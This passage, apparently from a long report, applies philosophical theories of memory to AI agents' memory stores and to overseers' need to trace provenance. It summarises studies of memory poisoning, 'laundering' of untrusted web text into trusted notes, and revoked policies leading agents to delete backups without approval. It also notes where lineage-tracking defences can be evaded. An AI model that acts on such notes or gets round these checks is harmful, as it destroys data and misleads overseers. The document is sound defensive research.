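The theorem is about skills and has little bearing on records of particular events. However skilled an agent becomes, it can't work out from general principles whether Dana approved a particular deletion, so it needs a record. Xu and colleagues recommend external stores for this sort of material, including tool outputs and evidence with a source, because people can inspect, filter and delete it. They classify the external store as "episodic", the psychologists' term for memory of particular events. When they deny that it is true memory, they mean that the agent hasn't learned anything lasting.

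An overseer would be worse off if the agent's experience went into its weights. There would be no entry about Dana to open, and an error could be harder to find and undo. It also isn't clear that the causal theory would count the result as a memory of her approval, since a model trained on a thousand approvals might answer that Dana approved simply because she nearly always does.

An instruction hidden in a web page normally affects an agent for one session, but if the agent saves it as a note, it can affect later sessions too. In a simple model from Xu and colleagues, each contact with outside content has a probability p of leaving a harmful entry that the agent could later retrieve, so the probability of at least one such entry after m contacts is 1 − (1 − p)^m. If p is one in 1,000, that probability is 63% after 1,000 contacts. The model isn't a forecast, because it assumes that contacts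 are independent and that nobody detects or deletes harmful entries. But since the risk grows with each contact, an agent shouldn't trust its notes as readily as Otto trusts his.

### Can an agent relearn and still remember?

If an agent's notes are like marks on a palm, the agent relearns its past in every session. Most philosophers hold that relearning can't be remembering. Álvarez challenges this view with three arguments, each starting from a different theory of memory.

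Simulationists hold that remembering requires only that a properly functioning system construct the representation. A person can naturally forget something that happened when they were three, hear about it from their parents, forget hearing about it, and later picture it accurately. Their memory system may be working properly throughout, so a simulationist has no good reason to deny that they remember the event.

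The next argument concerns causal theories in which many experiences shape each trace. When Gray tells Kent about his accident, the telling can be one of those experiences. If the trace blends its sources, nobody can separate the accident's contribution from the rest, which is a problem for a defender who requires that the accident itself contributed. The third argument uses Werning's theory, according to which a vivid account can leave a trace in the listener.

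None of this is a problem for a classical causal theorist, who requires a trace of the original experience to survive. Álvarez thinks followers of the newer theories can exclude relearning only by appealing to intuition. Robins, for example, compares remembering to doing perfectly in an exam after studying, and relearning to doing so with a notecard up your sleeve. Álvarez suggests treating such intuitions as clues to what people assume about remembering. They seem to assume that it provides first-hand information, that it is a special way of retaining information, and that the person remembering knows where the information came from.

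An overseer can check an agent for each of these features separately. The information is first-hand if the agent copied Dana's message into its store, even though it has to read the message again every morning, but not if Priya re-entered the approval after a crash. An agent that has just opened a file can usually cite it as the source, because the file's name is still in its context. Kent, by contrast, has forgotten that Gray told him about the accident. An agent ends up in his position only if something later removes the file's name and leaves the claim. An overseer can therefore require agents to cite the notes they rely on, whether or not relearning counts as remembering.

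### Whose past does a shared record describe?

A first-hand record can still mislead if the agent reading it didn't write it. A company may run many instances of the same agent on one shared store, or start a new agent from a copy of an old one's files. Philosophers have long debated which of two copies would be the original person. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) observes that such questions become practical once agents persist, migrate and replicate, and that the answers affect accountability.

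Suppose instance A of the deployment agent checks the new backup copies and writes "I verified the new copies" in the shared store. The next morning, instance B reads the entry and tells an overseer, "I verified the new copies." The entry is accurate, but B wrongly reports A's check as its own.

In *Persons and Their Pasts*, Shoemaker (1970) argues that ordinary memory doesn't allow this mistake. Your memory of John shouting at a rally may be perfect even if the man was actually John's double. But if you accurately remember shouting, you can't be wrong only about who shouted. Shoemaker traces this to the requirement that people can remember only what they themselves were aware of at the time. He defines quasi-memory by weakening that requirement so that the person who was aware of the event can be someone else. B's relation to the entry is much like quasi-memory.

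Shoemaker then argues that people could learn very little from quasi-memories if these only had to match somebody's past experience, with no causal connection to it. Someone might quasi-remember a stone rolling from the top of a hill to the bottom. The first half could match what one person saw, and the second half what another person saw on a different hill with a different stone, so perhaps no stone ever rolled all the way down.

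A shared store can combine events in the same way. Suppose A verified the new copies on one server, and B then deleted the old backups on another server with the same folder names. The store might contain the entry "Verified the new copies, then deleted the old backups". Each half of the entry matches something that happened, but nobody verified the copies that were meant to replace the deleted backups.

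Shoemaker finds that a causal requirement removes much of the difficulty. If a quasi-memory must also come from the past experience through a continuous causal chain of the right kind, then anyone who can trace the chain can find out when and where the event took place. For an overseer, this is a better argument for the causal requirement than the case of Kent, because it doesn't depend on intuitions about the word "remember". Several events can fit the same description, and an overseer can tell which one a record came from by tracing its history.

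The chain can also branch. Shoemaker imagines a person who splits in two like an amoeba, so that both offshoots quasi-remember the life before the split. An agent can be split this way by copying a folder. If the company copies the deployment agent on 10 March, both copies will have the entry about 3 March, which comes from a single reading of Dana's message. An overseer who questions both copies will hear the same answer twice, but from what is still only one witness. After 10 March, the copies have separate histories.

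Shoemaker doubts that someone who recalls doing something cruel should feel no remorse just because another offshoot of the same person recalls it too. Similarly, copying an agent doesn't make either copy's inherited faults less important. If the original saved a bad rule, such as "Dana doesn't need to be asked about backups", an overseer who deletes it from one copy's notes still has to delete it from the other's.

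In another of Shoemaker's examples, the body stores memories in the blood, and a transfusion gives the patient a few of the donor's. As long as the patient's own memories outnumber those from any one donor, an action that the patient recalls from the inside is more likely to be the patient's than any other particular person's. An agent that has imported a few notes from another agent could reason the same way. But if 50 instances write equally often to one store, only one entry in 50 is the reader's own, and the reader is no more likely to have written a given entry than any other instance is.

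Gareth Evans argued that quasi-memory could not give anyone knowledge of another person's past. Salje (2024), in *Remember me?*, explains his objection with a case in which surgeons move part of Earl's brain into Larry's. Larry now seems to remember looking up at the windows of the Sagrada Familia, which Earl has visited but Larry hasn't. Evans held that an apparent memory of doing something is always an apparent memory of doing it oneself. On his view, Larry therefore has an illusion about his own past rather than knowledge of Earl's.

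Morgan's *Memory without identity* defends Evans with a comparison. Suppose someone else's pain causes you to have an itch, which you mistake for a pain. You are wrong to think you are in pain, but nobody would say you had detected a real pain and were mistaken only about whose it was. Morgan thinks we should say the same about transplanted memories. Roache's *A defence of quasi-memory* (2006) sides with Shoemaker, arguing that from a quasi-memory of doing something, you can infer that somebody did it, and that whether it was you is a further question.

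An overseer can follow Roache's rule for written records without settling the dispute about people. Evans's objection depends on memories seeming to be one's own, and a written record doesn't have to be in the first person. Bernecker argues in *Further thoughts on memory* that third-person memories could in principle pass from one person to another, because they don't refer back to the rememberer. Similarly, "Instance A verified the new copies" remains true whichever instance reads it.

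"I verified the new copies" is much less clear. Salje distinguishes three people that "I" might refer to in Larry's thought: the one having it, the one whose experience gave it its content, and the one whose brain tissue sustains it. The first is Larry and the second is Earl, but there may be no single answer to who the third is. If B repeats A's note, the first is B and the second is A. The nearest thing to the brain tissue is the model, which both instances share. Salje suspects that our ordinary concept doesn't determine which of the three "I" refers to, because they are normally the same person. Developers can avoid the problem by having the software record which instance wrote each entry.

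### Does the word "memory" add anything?

An overseer might reply that none of this matters, because they need good evidence and calling a record a memory doesn't make it better evidence. The chat system's log of Dana's message isn't anyone's memory, but it is better evidence of her approval than the agent's note. The colleague who asked Dana over lunch may also have written a more accurate entry than the agent would have.

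Michaelian similarly suggested in 2012 that, for people, we should perhaps drop the distinction between genuine and merely apparent memories, because the same system produces both and the category of genuine memory "plays no explanatory role". He wrote that what matters is whether the system gets things right. The word "memory" can also do harm, because a manager who hears that the agent "remembers" the approval may imagine a witness, when all that exists is a nine-word entry that anyone with the team's access key could have typed.

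Much of this is correct. An entry supports the claim that Dana approved equally well whether the store is more like the metal box or the marked palm. An overseer who has Dana's original message can determine whether she approved without deciding whether the agent's note is a memory.

The best reply is that the overseer also wants to know why the agent acted, and good evidence that Dana approved the deletion doesn't show that. Suppose the chat archive proves that she approved it at 1 p.m., an hour before the agent deleted the backups, but the harness never passed her message to the agent. The agent deleted them because the disk was nearly full. An overseer who asks only for good evidence of the approval will find it and stop investigating. The agent will then go back to work, still willing to delete backups without permission. A causal theorist would have asked whether the approval left a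 trace in the agent's records that helped cause the deletion, and would have found that it left none.

These are also questions about evidence, but the demand for good evidence doesn't by itself lead an overseer to ask them, whereas the causal theory does. An overseer can drop the word "memory" without losing anything, provided they still trace the causal chain from the event to the record and from the record to what the agent did.

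## What is lost when a language model summarises and merges its records?

When a model consolidates its records, the agent's entry can change in meaning even though an unbroken causal chain still connects it to Dana's message.

Suppose that on 3 March Dana wrote to the agent, "Deleting the old backups is probably fine, but let me check with Priya", then forgot about it and never gave a plain yes. The store already contained a note that on 26 February she had approved deleting old test data, and a rule to ask her before deleting any backups. Five operations can turn her message into the approval entry, though products combine them differently and some skip a few.

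| Operation | The entry afterwards | The link to Dana's message |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction: a model picks claims out of the transcript | "Dana said deleting the old backups was probably fine (3 March)" | The message produced the entry, but her plan to check with Priya is gone |
| Merging: the model combines the claim with an existing note | "Dana is fine with deleting old test data (26 February) and old backups (3 March)" | The entry has two sources, and her firm yes to one request now covers her hesitant answer to the other |
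| Conflict resolution: the model drops the rule to ask Dana first, because the new entry seems to replace it | The same | The message has removed a rule that Dana never withdrew |
| Summarising: the model shortens the notes | "Dana approved deleting the old backups on 3 March" | The message is still a cause of the entry, but "approved" comes from the model |
| Deletion: the software discards the transcript and earlier notes | The same | Nobody can compare the entry with the message |

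Dana's message is an operative cause of the entry throughout, so a provenance record listing it as the source would be correct. But the entry fails the causal theory's preservation condition. It would have been different if Dana had refused and the same if she had given a plain yes, so an overseer can't use it to tell whether she said "yes" or "probably".

Removing "probably" makes a sentence stronger, so a summary can break Bernecker's rule against gaining content even when the model mostly removed words. It is safer to check whether the new entry follows from the old one, and "Dana approved" doesn't follow from "Dana said it was probably fine".

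### Invented and missing entries

Most tests of memory systems only check whether an agent answers questions correctly at the end, so they can't show which operation caused a mistake. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured extraction and updating separately. They generated long conversations between an AI assistant and 20 invented users, listed nearly 15,000 facts that a memory system should store, and ran the conversations through several memory products. They used GPT-4o to mark the results.

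| System | Share of the listed facts it stored | Accuracy of what it stored | Share of false details it stored | Updates it made correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 43% | 26% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 48% | 16% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 19% | 5% |
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 55% | 62% |
| Zep | not measurable | not measurable | not measurable | 47% |

The false details were things that the assistant mentioned and the user never confirmed. In one example, the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark had been supportive, the user thanks Linda and Joseph, and the system stores Mark. If the deployment agent writes "I'll take that as your approval" and Dana doesn't reply, a system that makes this mistake could store an approval that came only from the agent.

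Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, a company linked to MemOS, which stored the most facts but also the most false details. The results also depend heavily on conversation length. When the researchers added irrelevant dialogue to bring each user's history to about a million tokens (word fragments), Mem0 stored only 3% of the listed facts.

These error rates aren't inherent in extraction. *MemReader* (2026) reports 95.66% accuracy on the shorter version of the same test for a small model trained to extract memories. Even so, an accurate entry may omit the part of the message that mattered.

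### How a guess becomes a fact

Lin and colleagues take their example of notes that overstate a user's claim from *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In each of the paper's 1,600 tasks, a user makes a claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then wipe the conversation and ask three neutral questions in a new one, so the agent can carry the claim over only in its notes. They tested 16 models in two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw.

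In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, and in 25.0% it left out that the claim came from the user. One user remarked that throwing things away was never the right way to deal with a cluttered room. The agent saved this as a preference for keeping everything. In the next chat, when the user wanted a guide for clients, the agent wrote one that told them to catalogue every item.

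Later answers relied on a user's claim in 68.1% of runs in which the agent had saved it, compared with 35.6% of runs in which it had not. The agents chose what to save, so they may have saved the claims they already found convincing. But among runs of the same task, the gap was still 28 points. Newer models relied on users' claims less overall, but they did so more than twice as often when they had saved the claim (40.8%) as when they had not (16.8%).

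Mao and colleagues also tested two ways to reduce the agent's later reliance on a saved claim, using only one model, MiniMax-M3. When the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note, reliance fell from 36.3% to 30.3% in Hermes-Agent and from 37.9% to 31.6% in OpenClaw. When the user instead took the claim back in conversation, the rates fell only to 33.6% and 35.1%. About three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two requests to edit them, so an overseer who asks an agent to correct its store should open the store and check that the correction was made.

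The wording of a note can change what an agent does. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave five models a memory about Alice, who was only allowed to view files, and asked them to decide on access requests. When the memory was "Alice's clearance is admin", each model wrongly granted 81% of the requests. When it was "Alice is *probably* an admin", two models granted none and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. Attributing the unhedged claim to a user made a clear difference to only one model. These are small, constructed tests on models that are no longer current, but they suggest that recording who made a claim won't make up for losing "probably".

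Whether a doubt survives summarising depends partly on how it was written down. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) presents each of 60 claims with the doubt either in brackets or in a labelled field such as "CERTAINTY: unverified". A model then had to compress eight notes into 25 or 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt for 14% of the bracketed versions and 30% of the labelled ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it for 41% and 56%. Making the bracketed remark longer didn't help.

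Those word limits are much tighter than most products need, so ordinary summaries should omit fewer of the doubts in the original records. Kwon also cites an earlier finding that 55% of the notes models wrote from hearsay in conversation failed to preserve the claim's original status, compared with 7% of notes from business email. This is a problem for companies whose engineers approve things in chat.

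### When the facts change

Conflict resolution is supposed to replace entries that have gone out of date. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, no system made more than about two-thirds of the necessary updates. Wrong updates were rare, at around 1% or less. Most failures were missed updates, often because the system had never stored the original fact.

A model can also resolve only the conflicts that appear in its input. Kwon gave Mem0 and LangMem conversations in which someone mentions that Alice has become an admin. When the same conversation later reported that she had lost the role, both products corrected their entry, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When she lost the role but the conversation didn't mention it, both kept the promotion as a current fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. Kwon used only four conversations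 of each kind, but it is easy to see how the problem could arise. Dana might tell Priya in a meeting to keep the old backups after all, and the agent's store would not show it.

Replacing old entries seems to bring the agent little benefit. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, audited nearly 34,000 decisions that Mem0 made about what to store from one set of test conversations. Updates and deletions made up 4.39% of the decisions, and only 1.90% of all decisions changed or removed stored text. When the researchers stopped Mem0 from updating or deleting anything, its accuracy on questions about the conversations rose from 67.36% to 69.42%. An overseer would also benefit from this change, because the old wording would still be there.

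### Rewriting the same notes again and again

Many agents revise their notes after every task, so small errors can accumulate. The most thorough study of this is *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which uses ARC-AGI puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one.

GPT-5.4 first solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. The researchers then showed it the correct solutions one at a time and had it revise its written lessons after each. After several rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same 19 puzzles. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the results give it as the success rate.) When the model instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the decline came from the repeated revision and not from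 the quality of the solutions.

The result held on a larger set of 33 puzzles, where average accuracy over ten runs fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of consolidation. Four other models, working as coding agents with full control of their own notes, all improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 78% without notes, peaked at 80% and then fell to 68%.

To find out which part of the process does the harm, Zhang and colleagues limited what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its notes:

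| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the existing ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, without seeing the existing ones | 70.0% |
| Write no notes and keep the original examples | 76.6% |

They call rewriting the most damaging single step, but on these figures banning it gains about 7 points, and hiding the existing notes from the model gains another 20. Earlier errors that influence new notes seem to matter at least as much as rewriting. A store that never overwrites anything keeps the old wording for the overseer, but it doesn't stop those errors from influencing new notes. If the note "Dana is fine with deletions" is in view when Dana sends another hesitant message, the model may well record a second approval.

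The study also found that models merge experiences that don't belong together and drop the conditions under which a lesson applies. When the model had to consolidate after every batch of puzzles, it routinely combined different types of puzzle in one lesson, although it could tell them apart when it could keep the originals. The merged entry about test data and backups contains the same mistake. It also illustrates for an overseer the simulationists' point that one trace can have many sources.

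These experiments tested lessons for solving tasks, so they don't show how often a model would corrupt a record of a particular event. But there is little reason to expect consolidation to suit approvals better, because an approval has to remain about one deletion on one day, while a lesson is supposed to become general.

### Keeping the original

The obvious remedy is to keep the transcript and search it when someone asks a question. Bao and colleagues tested a simple version. Their program cuts the conversation into overlapping pieces of 256 tokens and finds the 128 pieces closest in meaning to the question. A second model picks the best 15 of these, and the answering model reads them in their original wording.

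This approach came first in six of seven comparisons with 12 memory systems, although some of its leads were tiny. Additional processing made it worse. On one collection of tests, it scored 48.3% without that processing, 28.7% when a model first broke the conversation into separate facts, and 42.5% when the researchers added summaries.

For questions about facts that had changed or depended on other facts, Bao and colleagues also checked whether a system that retrieved the right answer had retrieved the steps that led to it. Searching the original text did so 62% of the time, compared with 48% for Mem0 and 10% for another system, MemU. These steps matter more to an overseer than to an agent, which can often manage with the answer alone. An overseer who finds "Dana approved" needs to see what the agent asked her and what she replied.

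Other designs keep the original and add a summary. The best-documented is MemMachine (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which stores every message unchanged and indexes it sentence by sentence. When a search finds a message, the system also considers the one before it and the two after it, so a search for Dana's "probably fine" would usually bring up the question she was answering.

MemMachine used 78% fewer input tokens than Mem0 and correctly answered 93.0% of the questions in the LongMemEval benchmark, in tests by Wang and colleagues, who work for the company that makes it. Bao and colleagues list a score of only 74.33% for MemMachine on the same benchmark with a different answering model, so much of the result depends on the set-up. MemMachine also needs database software that simpler systems don't. It keeps a profile of each user, which a model extracts and revises, so an agent could still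 act on a mistake in the profile even though the same system stores the message that disproves it.

*RaMem* (Yang, Kan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different loss, which it calls "context collapse". Once a model has reduced a conversation to short entries, several may look relevant to a question although only one is about the right occasion. The RaMem system labels each entry with the time of the event, the session in which it came up and the people involved. It then works out which time or people the question refers to and puts matching entries first. If Dana answered requests about old backups on both 3 and 10 March, this would help the agent find the entry for the right date.

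With GPT-4o, RaMem's answers scored an average of 51.7 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 39.1 for SimpleMem, the strongest earlier system Yang and colleagues tested. RaMem also improved results with three other models, and it did at least as well as SimpleMem with half as many retrieved entries. However, it needs an extra step to analyse each question, and it depends on correct labels. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the time labels among the entries, the right entry appeared in the top ten for 24% of time-related questions, down from 81%.

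RaMem restores the setting of a record but not its wording, because each entry is still a model's restatement of the conversation. An overseer could use it to find the 3 March session but would need the transcript to learn that Dana had said "probably".

### Is this just what human memory does?

People also reconstruct the past from incomplete material and make similar errors. Zhang and colleagues compare consolidation in agents to a 1932 finding by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett that stories lose their particular details as people retell them. The participants in the office study who remembered telephones that weren't there made a related mistake, filling a gap with something typical. A model makes much the same mistake when it summarises a hesitant reply as an ordinary approval.

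When a person recalls an event, the memory trace itself becomes open to change, as the propranolol experiments suggest, and nobody can go back to the earlier version. Software, by contrast, can write a summary into a new file and leave the original message untouched, as Anthropic's dreaming process does with the store it starts from. So even if simulationists are right that remembering is always reconstruction, a developer can build an agent that remembers in this way without destroying the evidence.

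A simulationist might argue that consolidation makes an agent's memory more reliable overall. Zhang and colleagues' results count against this for current models, but better models may consolidate well. The overseer would still want the original record to check a disputed summary.

The overseer needs both the original and the summary as it was worded on the day of the deletion, because even a false summary can explain why the agent acted.

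### The case against keeping everything

Storage is the weakest objection to keeping the original text. A million tokens of English take up roughly four megabytes, and building summaries can take far longer than indexing the original. When Bao and colleagues fed a conversation of about that length into several systems, indexing the original text took 20 minutes, while the slowest system that finished took almost 27 hours.

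A long history is harder to use well than a short one. In the same study, giving the answering model 120 pieces of text instead of 15 lowered its score by nearly 15 points. Zhang and colleagues accept that an agent can't rely on raw records forever, because they grow without limit and are hard to apply to new problems. This is a good reason for the agent to work from summaries, but not a reason to delete the originals.

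Privacy is a better reason to delete the original records. Dana's message might also have said that she was at the hospital with her son, which the agent doesn't need to know and a summary would probably omit. Lin and colleagues warn that sensitive material can pile up indefinitely without expiry dates or a way for users to delete entries. A company may also be legally required to erase personal data when someone asks.

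Deleting a record doesn't delete the entries a model has derived from it. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent learned new procedures from harmful old ones and performed worse. Removing only the old procedures recovered little of the lost performance. Removing everything derived from them as well recovered more, but not all. Personal details can spread through summaries and merged notes in the same way, so a company that wants to erase those details has to know which entries derive from which. Restoring an earlier copy of the store to repair a bad merge can also bring back data that someone had asked the company to delete.

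These aims conflict less if the company keeps only some of the original messages. It could keep those behind irreversible actions, such as deleting backups, for a fixed period and let only investigators open them. The agent could also quote the decisive words in its entry: "Dana, 3 March: 'probably fine, but let me check with Priya'". The quotation takes little more space than "Dana approved deleting the old backups on 3 March" and leaves out the hospital. If the company later has to erase the quotation too, it should delete every summary that depends on it or mark each one as impossible to check.

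## What must a record's history show before an overseer can trust it?

Keeping Dana's original message helps an overseer only if something links it to the entries that came from it. The causal theory is a good guide to what that link should contain, because software can note something about each of the theory's conditions when it makes a record.

| Causal condition | Field in the record | What it helps to exclude | What the record alone can't show |
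|---|---|---|---|
| Experience of the event | The source of the information, and who or what observed the event | A second-hand entry that passes for the agent's own, like the one the colleague typed in after lunch | Whether the observer really saw the event |
| Operative link | The process that wrote the entry, and the input it had | An entry that the agent filled in by habit, in a session that Dana's message never reached | Whether the message affected what the agent wrote |
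| Unbroken chain | A pointer from each version to the version or versions before it | Relearning through Priya, or a merger of two approvals, that looks like a single record | Whether a pointer is missing |
| Limits of accuracy | A pointer to the original, and a stated confidence | "Probably fine" turning into "approved" | Whether the stated confidence is justified |

### What the fields leave open

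Source and observer need separate fields because they can differ. When Priya re-entered the approval from the agent's status update, the update was her source, but the agent was still the only observer of the approval. An overseer who sees both fields won't mistake her for a second witness. But anyone who can write to the store could falsify either field, so the overseer has to check them against the chat archive or ask the people involved.

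The input shows whether the agent had a chance to learn of the approval. If it contained nothing from Dana, the agent guessed or relied on something else. If it contained her message, the agent may still have written "approved" out of habit. Bernecker's standard was whether a refusal would have led to a different entry, and a record of what happened can't show this. To test it, the overseer would have to give the same model the same input with Dana's yes changed to a no.

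A missing pointer is hard to detect because the history still looks complete when a consolidation step merges two notes and lists only one as a source. Lin and colleagues therefore require every entry's history to lead back to the original write through each summary and merger, and they would test this on runs whose true history the tester knows. The history doesn't have to preserve the text of a deleted source. A company could erase the message in which Dana mentioned the hospital and still show that an entry came from it.

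A confidence score can be ambiguous. If Dana writes that deleting the backups is "probably fine", a score of 90% could describe her confidence that deletion is safe, the agent's confidence that she wrote those words, or the agent's guess about whether she will object. The safer approach is to quote Dana and use the confidence field only for doubts about the record itself, such as a poor transcription of a phone call.

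How far an overseer can trust a field depends on who filled it in. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of evidence tracing, distinguish links that the harness records as it runs, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent declares. They consider the agent's declarations the weakest, since a model can cite a passage it didn't use. If the deployment agent types "source: Dana's message" into its own note, the overseer has only the agent's claim that the note came from that message. A harness record of which messages were in the prompt would at least show the overseer what the agent could have read.

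*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory system with most of these fields. Each entry has a writer, a time, a trust level, a list of the earlier entries that contributed to it, a weight for each contribution, and checksums of the source and the whole prompt. It has no field for confidence. An overseer can use the checksums to confirm that a saved copy of the prompt is the right one, but can't use them to reconstruct a prompt that nobody saved.

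### The approval entry as a graph

A list of fields becomes awkward when an entry has several sources and several versions. The web standard PROV represents such a history as a graph. Its points are things, such as messages and entries, activities, such as writing or merging, and the people or programs responsible. Four kinds of link cover most of what an overseer needs:

- An activity *used* a thing if it had that thing as input.
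- A thing was *generated by* the activity that produced it.
- A thing was *derived from* another if its content came from the other's.
- A thing is *attributed to* whoever bears responsibility for it.

Suppose Dana writes on 3 March, "You can delete the old backups once the new copies are verified." The agent saves the usual nine-word entry, which leaves out the condition, and deletes the backups on 5 March. The next day, Priya notices the omission and adds a correction.

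| Thing or activity | Link | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's message | attributed to | Dana |
| First write, 3 March | used | Dana's message |
| Version 1, "Dana approved deleting the old backups on 3 March" | generated by | First write |
| Version 1 | derived from | Dana's message |
| Version 1 | attributed to | The deployment agent |
| Correction, 6 March | used | Version 1 and Dana's message |
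| Version 2, which adds "once the new copies are verified" | generated by | Correction |
| Version 2 | derived from | Version 1 and Dana's message |
| Version 2 | attributed to | Priya |

Priya's correction adds a new version and leaves version 1 in place. If she had overwritten version 1, the overseer would find the condition in the entry and could conclude that the agent had read it and ignored it. The graph shows that the agent's entry lacked the condition on 5 March. The agent's mistake was omitting it two days earlier, which needs a different fix. Ouyang and Hou's system handles deletion similarly. It keeps the original entry and appends a marker that identifies it and gives the reason for the deletion.

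Separating "used" from "derived from" also deals with the case of Marco, the contractor whose messages the agent had instructions to treat as Dana's. The graph would show that writing the entry used both Dana's message and Marco's, but that the entry was derived only from Marco's. The harness can log the inputs automatically, but somebody usually has to judge which of them supplied the content.

### When the old version stays in use

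If the store keeps version 1 for the overseer, the agent may find it in a search and act on it. The store therefore has to mark the old version as withdrawn and leave it out of the agent's search results.

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (September 2026), Shen, Toyoda and Leung tested whether five memory systems do this. They gave each system a revoked policy that allowed something harmful, along with the policy that replaced it. They then asked an ordinary question and let an agent choose between a safe and an unsafe action. The study covered nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials of each combination.

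No system enforced revocation in every case. When the two policies arrived as ordinary text, Cognee, LangMem and Mem0 never recorded that one had replaced the other. Zep marked some policies as revoked but didn't show the mark to the application, so developers couldn't filter by it. Graphiti showed the mark but still returned the revoked policy. Mem0 did the same when the researchers marked the old policy as expired and switched off a filter that is normally on.

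In those last two set-ups, the revoked policy came first in the search results every time, and the agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43%). The rate ranged from 15% to 60% across models, and the more capable models did no better as a group. The agents received the text of both policies without the mark, and nothing in the text showed which was current. Telling them to disregard superseded facts reduced the rate only to 37%. When the store filtered out revoked records, the rate was zero.

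In one scenario, the revoked policy required the agent to delete all backups if it suspected a breach, while the prompt forbade this without written approval from the chief information security officer. Agents still chose to delete them in 46% of trials. In the other four scenarios with an explicit prohibition, the rate was under 5%.

A provenance check doesn't catch any of this, as Shen and colleagues point out, because the revoked policy really did come from the organisation. The overseer also needs to know whether a record was still valid when the agent read it, so each record needs a status and a date. Guessing which record is older can make the agent less safe. Shen and colleagues built a guard that withholds the older of two conflicting records, and an early version judged age by position in the search results. On a store that gave no dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the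 revoked one, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%. The revised guard keeps both records and reports the conflict when it can't tell which is older.

### How summarising gives a text authority

A revoked policy at least had authority once. An agent can also end up acting on a text that never had any.

Suppose the deployment agent reads on a web page about storage that old backups can be deleted without approval. It saves a note in its own words: "Old backups don't need approval before deletion." The note looks just like the rules the agent has saved from Dana. Weeks later, the agent finds the note and deletes the backups. The page's author had no authority over the company's data, but the author's claim led the agent to delete some of it. The author may have intended this or may simply have been writing for home users.

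*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) calls this "laundering" and describes two other ways it can happen. A trusted tool may pass on an outsider's text, which then appears to come from the tool. Or several untrusted texts may make the same claim, and the agent may take their agreement as confirmation.

The web page caused the note, which is a fair record of what the page claimed. But the agent treats the note as a record of what the company allows, and for that purpose the causal chain is deviant, because it leads back to a stranger rather than to a decision by someone entitled to set company policy. An overseer can't tell this from the summary, which gives the agent's name in place of the stranger's.

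The chain would still be deviant if the note happened to be right. If the company did allow such deletions and the page's author had copied the rule from the company's handbook, the company's decision would be one of the note's causes, just as Kent's accident was one of the causes of his account. But the agent would have written down whatever rule the page contained, so an overseer still couldn't use the note to find out what the company had decided.

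Checking who wrote the note doesn't help, because the agent did write it. The note must have no more authority than the page, and three recent defences try to ensure this.

### Tracking lineage

MemLineage gives each entry a trust level T from 0 (trusted) to 3 (from an outside source). A new entry takes its level from its parents, the earlier entries that were in the prompt when the model wrote it. Each parent p has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new entry c, and only parents above a threshold τ count:

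T(c) = the highest T(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ.

If the web page has level 3 and its weight of 0.9 exceeds the threshold of 0.3, the note also gets level 3. The agent can still use the note to answer questions about storage, but the software blocks sensitive actions that rely on it. Ouyang and Hou prove that distrust passes down a chain of any length if every weight in the chain is above the threshold.

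That condition is demanding because influence can fade with each rewriting. In one of their simulations, the first weight is 0.9 and each later one is 0.7 times the one before. The third is 0.9 × 0.7² = 0.44, which is above the threshold of 0.3, but the fifth is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ = 0.22, which is below it. After five rewritings, the software no longer links the note to the web page. The note then counts as trusted, because it has no parent above the threshold.

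Ouyang and Hou tested MemLineage mainly with scripted attacks. Without a defence, all three types of attack succeeded. Verifying signatures stopped one of them, while MemLineage stopped all three without blocking any of four legitimate tasks. In smaller tests with live models and no defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials (25%) and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10 (20%). Neither did so with MemLineage, but with so few trials, their true rates with it could still be as high as 16% and 28%, respectively.

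In tests, attacks got past the defense if the outside source was missing from the list of parents, or if its weight was 0.2 and the threshold 0.3. A stricter setting refuses any sensitive action based on a memory with no parents, but it also refuses legitimate reminders that a user stored directly.

The software can count everything in the prompt as a full parent instead of estimating each source's influence. This includes every recorded source that mattered, but also many that contributed nothing. Lin and colleagues report the effect in LinEra, a system that counts everything in the model's input as a source and erases every memory derived from a deleted message. When the model summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73% of the derived memories. When it summarised four messages at a time, the figure was 3.8%. Small batches also help an overseer, because an entry with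 four possible sources is much easier to check than one with 400.

### Labelling information as it flows

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) attach two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When a model processes several pieces together, nobody can tell for certain which of them shaped its answer, so the answer inherits all their restrictions. A single untrusted input makes the answer untrusted. If Dana, Priya and Marco may read one document, and Priya, Marco and another colleague may read a second, only Priya and Marco may read a summary of both.

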